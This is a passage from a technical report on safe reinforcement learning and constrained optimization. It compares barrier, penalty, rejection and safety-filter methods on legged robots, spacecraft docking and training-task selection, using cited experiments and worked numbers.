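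The remaining defense limits how far the optimizer may move from behavior already known to be safe, and it needs no model of the constraint. Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe policy. If the safe policy fails 1% of the time and the cap is 3, the new policy can fail at most 3% of the time, and it can never take an action that the safe policy never takes.

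The simple bound is loose, so the method uses data from the safe policy to find a larger cap that still meets the user's risk tolerance. It starts with the safest cap, tries larger ones in order, and stops before the first that fails, so it can't jump to a risky policy that happens to look good. In a test on designing biological molecules, moderate caps improved the results because the optimizer spent fewer trials on infeasible designs. The method also has to account for the policy changing its own data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that standard calibration guarantees do not directly apply when each update affects the data that comes next.

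### When selection does little harm

Selection matters much less when the errors are small compared with the violations. If the standard deviation in the first example falls from 0.25 to 0.1, an unsafe candidate needs an error of five standard deviations to pass. The chance that at least one of 100 unsafe candidates passes drops from 90% to 0.003%, and even with a million candidates it is only 25%. Slight violations are harder to keep out. A candidate with a true slack of −0.05 still passes 31% of the time.

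A weak search also limits the damage, because someone who compares only three designs is unlikely to hit a rare error. Similar candidates tend to share the same error, so 100 small variations on one design may amount to only a few independent tries. Gradient-based search is an exception when the gradient includes the learned slack, as it does with a barrier. The gradient can then lead the search directly to points where the slack is overestimated.

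The argument is also weaker when the best option is far from the boundary. If no unsafe option offers a higher reward, an optimizer with a rejection rule gains nothing by picking one, however wrong the estimates are. A barrier can still favor an unsafe option whose slack is overestimated. Suppose the best option has a reward of 1 and a slack of 2, and an unsafe option has a reward of 0.95 and an estimated slack of 4. With η = 0.1, the safe option scores 1.07 and the unsafe one 1.09.

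## Comparing barriers with penalties and rejection on the same task

A barrier needs the numerical slack and strictly feasible start described in the first section, as well as a region that the optimizer can cross without leaving it. Checking these conditions is often enough to choose between a barrier, a penalty and rejection before running any experiments.

### Conditions that rule out a barrier

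Some constraints have no slack to measure, such as the requirement that a maze have a way out. If the slack s is 1 for mazes that have one and 0 for those that don't, the barrier term −η log s is zero for every permitted maze and infinite for every other, which is the same as rejection. A count of failures measures violation, so it suits a penalty. For example, a program that fails 3 of 100 tests is closer to working than one that fails 60. But the count doesn't measure slack, because it is zero for every correct program.

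Barrier methods need a feasible start, which a randomly initialized policy rarely provides. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), who train legged robots with the barrier method IPO in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, temporarily loosen the limit. The temporary limit is the real limit d or the current constraint value plus 2% of d, whichever is larger. If d is 25 and the constraint value is 40, the temporary limit is 40.5, and it falls with the constraint value as the policy improves.

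While the policy is over the real limit, the slack at the start of each update is always 2% of d. The barrier then pushes with a constant strength of η/(0.02·d), much like a linear penalty, and has the same threshold problem if the objective pulls harder. Dividing η by ten or making the 2% margin ten times wider weakens the push tenfold. Consistent with this, either change left the robot's unwanted body motion at about 0.45 m/s, over the limit of 0.35, whereas the original settings gave 0.32.

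A barrier can handle an equality constraint if the constraint is given a tolerance, but the solution then drifts to one side. Suppose the toy problem (maximize x) requires x = 1, and the tolerance allows values between 0.99 and 1.01. With η = 0.001, the barrier solution is 1.009. A linear penalty κ·|x − 1| gives exactly 1 for any κ above 1.

### A permitted region in two pieces

Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, larger values are better, and the search starts at 0.5. The best allowed value is 3.

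With η = 0.1 and walls at 0 and 1, the barrier solution is x = 0.91. Lowering η moves the solution towards 1 but not past it, because small steps cannot cross a point where the barrier is infinite. A step longer than 1 could land in the second piece of the feasible set, where the slack is positive again, but the slope near the wall does not lead the algorithm to take one. The method finds the best value if it starts in the second piece.

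A quadratic penalty can cross the gap if it is weak enough. Let the violation be the distance to the nearest permitted point, which is at most 0.5, in the middle of the gap. The push back is then at most 0.5ρ, while the objective pulls with a strength of 1. With ρ = 10 the optimizer stops at 1.1. With ρ = 1.8 it crosses the gap, passes 3 and comes to rest at 3.56, and raising ρ to 1,000 then brings it back to 3.001. The usual schedule of starting weak and ending strong therefore solves this problem. (A linear penalty with κ = 0.9 also crosses, but it never stops beyond 3 until κ rises above 1.)

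Rejection can move the search across the gap if the proposals are wide enough. Suppose the search is at x = 1 and draws proposals from a normal distribution centered there. With a standard deviation of 1, about 14% of proposals land in the second piece. With 0.3, landing there takes about 2,300 tries on average, and with 0.1 it practically never happens. Wide proposals are less useful in problems with many variables, where most of them land outside the region.

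Penalties and rejection both try forbidden points on the way from one separate part of the allowed region to another, so an engineer tuning a real machine may have to settle for the part where the search started.

### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of keeping a policy's actions safe. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which can be random or come from a backup controller. Projection executes the nearest safe action, as the filters in earlier sections do. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions, as the text filter did by discarding tokens.

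The methods change which actions the policy explores. Suppose safe actions run from −1 to 1, and the policy's proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 1. Half of the proposals are above 1, and projection turns them all into 1. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking shrinks the full range onto the safe one, so if the full range is −2 to 2, a proposal of 1.5 becomes 0.75.

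The experiments compared three safety methods on balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor hovering despite disturbances, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods kept the system safe throughout training, while the unprotected algorithms still violated constraints after converging. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least.

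Projection had practical problems because it leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step and small numerical errors can leave the optimization problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless the user already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller. Their projection requires only that the next state lie inside an invariant set, so it acts only at the edge. A barrier filter with a smaller gain would start correcting earlier and leave more room, so these problems may not fully apply to it.

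Replacement also takes little computation, since it needs only one safe action. Masking has to check every action, which is easy when the list of actions is short. For continuous actions, the paper's version of masking works only if the safe range is a box with the same center as the full range.

### Ending episodes on violation

A strict form of rejection ends the episode at the first violation, so the policy loses all later reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, compare this with a graded version. After a violation, they multiply the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, where

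δ = p_max · (violation / largest recent violation)

If several constraints are violated, the largest δ applies. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit of 3 Nm by 0.3 Nm, the largest recent violation is 0.6 Nm, and p_max is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, so one such step reduces the remaining reward by an eighth. With γ = 0.99, a robot that does this at every step loses about 93% of its discounted total.

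In this report's terms, this is a penalty method. The penalty is a share of future reward, so it adjusts automatically when the rewards change.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in simulation, with more than 60 constraint terms and four random seeds:

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End on any violation | 0 | not applicable |
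| Graded, but with p_max = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| P3O (linear penalty) | 593.2 | 8% |
| Graded, with p_max = 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The first zero is probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so every episode ends before the policy can learn. In the successful version, p_max for most constraints rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can break a limit early on and learn to recover.

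The P3O result comes from Chane-Sane and colleagues' own implementation, which converged only after they turned two of its constraints into rewards. The comparison does not include a barrier method.

In tests on a real robot, with 40 attempts per obstacle, expressing the task itself (following a commanded velocity) as a constraint instead of a reward raised the average success rate from 79.4% to 90.6%. Most of the gain came from climbing stairs sideways, where the success rate doubled to 85%. The share of time spent over the torque limit also rose, from 0.5% to 1.7%.

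### A barrier against a penalty on legged robots

Kim and colleagues compared their modified IPO with P3O on rough simulated terrain, with 11 constraints:

| Measure | Limit | Barrier | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (higher is better) | none | −0.242 | −0.271 |
| Ability to cross terrain, from 0 to 1 | none | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Mismatch with the desired gait | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Joint angles out of range | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
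| Foot slip, m/s | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The barrier policy stayed further within these constraints and still earned more reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the barrier's slope inside the limits, which continues to discourage slipping after the policy satisfies the slip constraint. P3O's penalty has no slope there, so its policy settles at or near several limits. Less slipping also helps a robot do its task, so a barrier may not raise reward where safety and performance conflict more.

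This reverses the result of the earlier benchmark, in which IPO had more cost regret than P3O on seven of eight tasks. That benchmark covered all of training, while this table shows only the final policies. Kim and colleagues also loosened the limit, which gives IPO a feasible start, and replaced PPO with TRPO, whose line search can shorten a step that would cross the limit. Without these changes, IPO might not do as well.

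The time needed to compute each CPO update grew in proportion to the number of constraints, while the time for IPO hardly changed. This is a practical reason to avoid CPO when there are 11 constraints.

Limits can also be easier to set than penalty coefficients. Kim and colleagues trained a robot to trot and then tried to fix three faults: body contact, foot slip and the wrong gait. They needed nine rounds of training when they used penalty coefficients in the reward. The body-contact coefficient had to go from 1 to 10,000, and a slip coefficient of 10,000 stopped the slipping but cut the speed score from 0.96 to 0.78. With limits, they needed only three rounds, one per fault, because they could set a slip limit of 0.1 m/s directly. This is a single example from the method's own designers. The benefit comes from having explicit limits, so P3O and Lagrangian methods share it.

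### When the filter comes off

A policy trained with a safety filter may come to rely on it. In the earlier example of a point moving towards a wall, a policy that always proposes full speed never crashes, because the filter slows it down. If reward depends only on progress, the policy has no reason to learn to brake, and without the filter it hits the wall at full speed.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested them with and without a filter. In the main task, a spacecraft docks with another under a speed limit that tightens from about 0.41 m/s at 100 meters to 0.24 m/s at 20 meters. In the two-dimensional version, agents trained with PPO and a filter that simulates a backup maneuver docked successfully 92% of the time with the filter on and 34% with it off. The size of this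 drop varied with the random seed, and agents on an easier pendulum task showed no such drop.

With a different filter, which switches to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set, the success rate hides the problem:

| Training method (PPO) | Success with filter | Success without filter | Violations per episode without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
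| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, agent learns from the executed action | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with the filter and no penalty still docked 83% of the time when the filter was removed, but they broke a safety limit in about two thirds of their steps. (The episodes in the last row were very short, so 18 violations account for nearly every step.) Penalizing the filter's interventions during training almost eliminated the violations here. The penalty is less reliable with the backup-maneuver filter, where success in two dimensions still fell from 73% to 46% without the filter.

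The penalty without a filter was most consistently among the best methods, and Hamilton and colleagues prefer it unless training itself has to be safe. They also found that filters that switch at the last moment trained better agents than barrier filters. Agents with a barrier filter succeeded earlier but needed more data to reach a high reward, probably because early corrections leave less to explore. Krasowski and colleagues' results for replacement and projection are consistent with these findings.

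The last row of the table bears on a disagreement about whether to train on the action the policy proposed or the one executed after the filter's correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on the executed action, because the proposed action was never taken. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from any action. But PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, which may almost never choose the corrected action. Krasowski and colleagues got their best results by training on the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened.

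Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, make that penalty proportional to the squared correction. When the point is 0.1 from the wall and α = 2, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 1 to 0.2, so the squared correction is 0.64. A policy that proposes 0.2 moves identically and incurs no penalty. The best policy under this penalty therefore never needs correcting, though they note that a trained policy is not guaranteed to achieve this.

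They also show the opposite mismatch, in which a drone controller trained without the filter followed its path badly once the filter was on. Such controllers can chatter, repeatedly pushing against a limit and being stopped. Training with the filter and the penalty made the flight smoother.

Several recent methods therefore keep the same filter in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this critical because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and relies on the policy adapting to the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained in a filtered environment can still reach the best constrained performance. The filter must permit the actions this requires. In the wall example, no policy can make up the time lost to a filter with α =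 1.

Keeping the filter also simplifies verification. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety check on the filter.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a humanoid robot in simulation, filtering its actions and adding a barrier-based term to the reward. They remove the filter after training because the robot has little computing power to spare and its sensors are noisy. Without the filter, the robot avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs. Their proof covers the filtered system, so the evidence for safety without the filter is experimental.

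*Learning When to Act* (2026) tests a filter for controllers that also choose how long to wait between commands. Disabling the filter and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole, and by smaller factors on two other tasks. Because the test removes both together, it cannot show which of them helped.

### Choosing tasks for training

The same choice of method arises when a program generates training tasks for an agent. Rejection suits the requirement that a task be solvable, because a task either meets it or doesn't. The agent's success rate p is a matter of degree, and an agent usually learns little from tasks it always fails or always solves.

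POET, a 2019 method that generates obstacle courses along with the agents that learn to cross them, uses a hard acceptance band. Its "minimal criterion" admits a new course only if the agent's score on it is neither too low nor too high. Another approach is to score each task by p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. A logarithmic barrier that keeps p between 0 and 1 has the same maximizer, because

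log p + log(1 − p) = log[p(1 − p)]

The logarithm preserves order, so both scores rank any set of tasks identically. People who use p(1 − p) did not necessarily have a barrier in mind, since the expression is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result.

| Success rate p | Band from 0.1 to 0.9 | p(1 − p) | Its slope | Log barrier | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reject | 0 | 1 | −∞ | infinite |
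| 0.05 | reject | 0.048 | 0.9 | −3.05 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | accept | 0.09 | 0.8 | −2.41 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | accept | 0.21 | 0.4 | −1.56 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | accept | 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |

The band treats p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 alike, so it gives a task generator no direction for improvement. Both graded scores provide a direction, as long as the generator can estimate how its changes affect p.

The graded scores behave differently when added to another term, such as novelty. Suppose one task has a novelty of 1 and p = 0.5, while another has a novelty of 2 and p = 0. Adding p(1 − p) gives 1.25 and 2, so the task that the agent never solves scores higher. Adding a log barrier with η = 0.1 instead gives 0.86 and −∞, so the first task scores higher.

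The barrier's strictness causes trouble when p is an estimate. If the agent tries each task eight times, it fails all eight attempts on a task with p = 0.1 about 43% of the time. The estimated barrier is then −∞, however novel the task is. The estimate of p(1 − p) is also too low on average, but it averages 7/8 of the true value for every p, so the average ranking stays the same. The band also wrongly accepts a task with p = 0.05 about a third of the time.

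None of these scores can replace the solvability check. If a faulty grader passes answers at random half the time, the task has p = 0.5 for every agent, so it gets the highest possible score even though agents can't learn anything from it.

Easy tasks can also be worth keeping. Kim and colleagues unlock harder terrain once the robot's score on the hardest available stage passes a threshold, then sample evenly from all the unlocked stages. They report that this kept the policy from forgetting how to handle earlier terrain. By contrast, under p(1 − p), a task that the agent solves 99% of the time would get only 4% of the maximum score.
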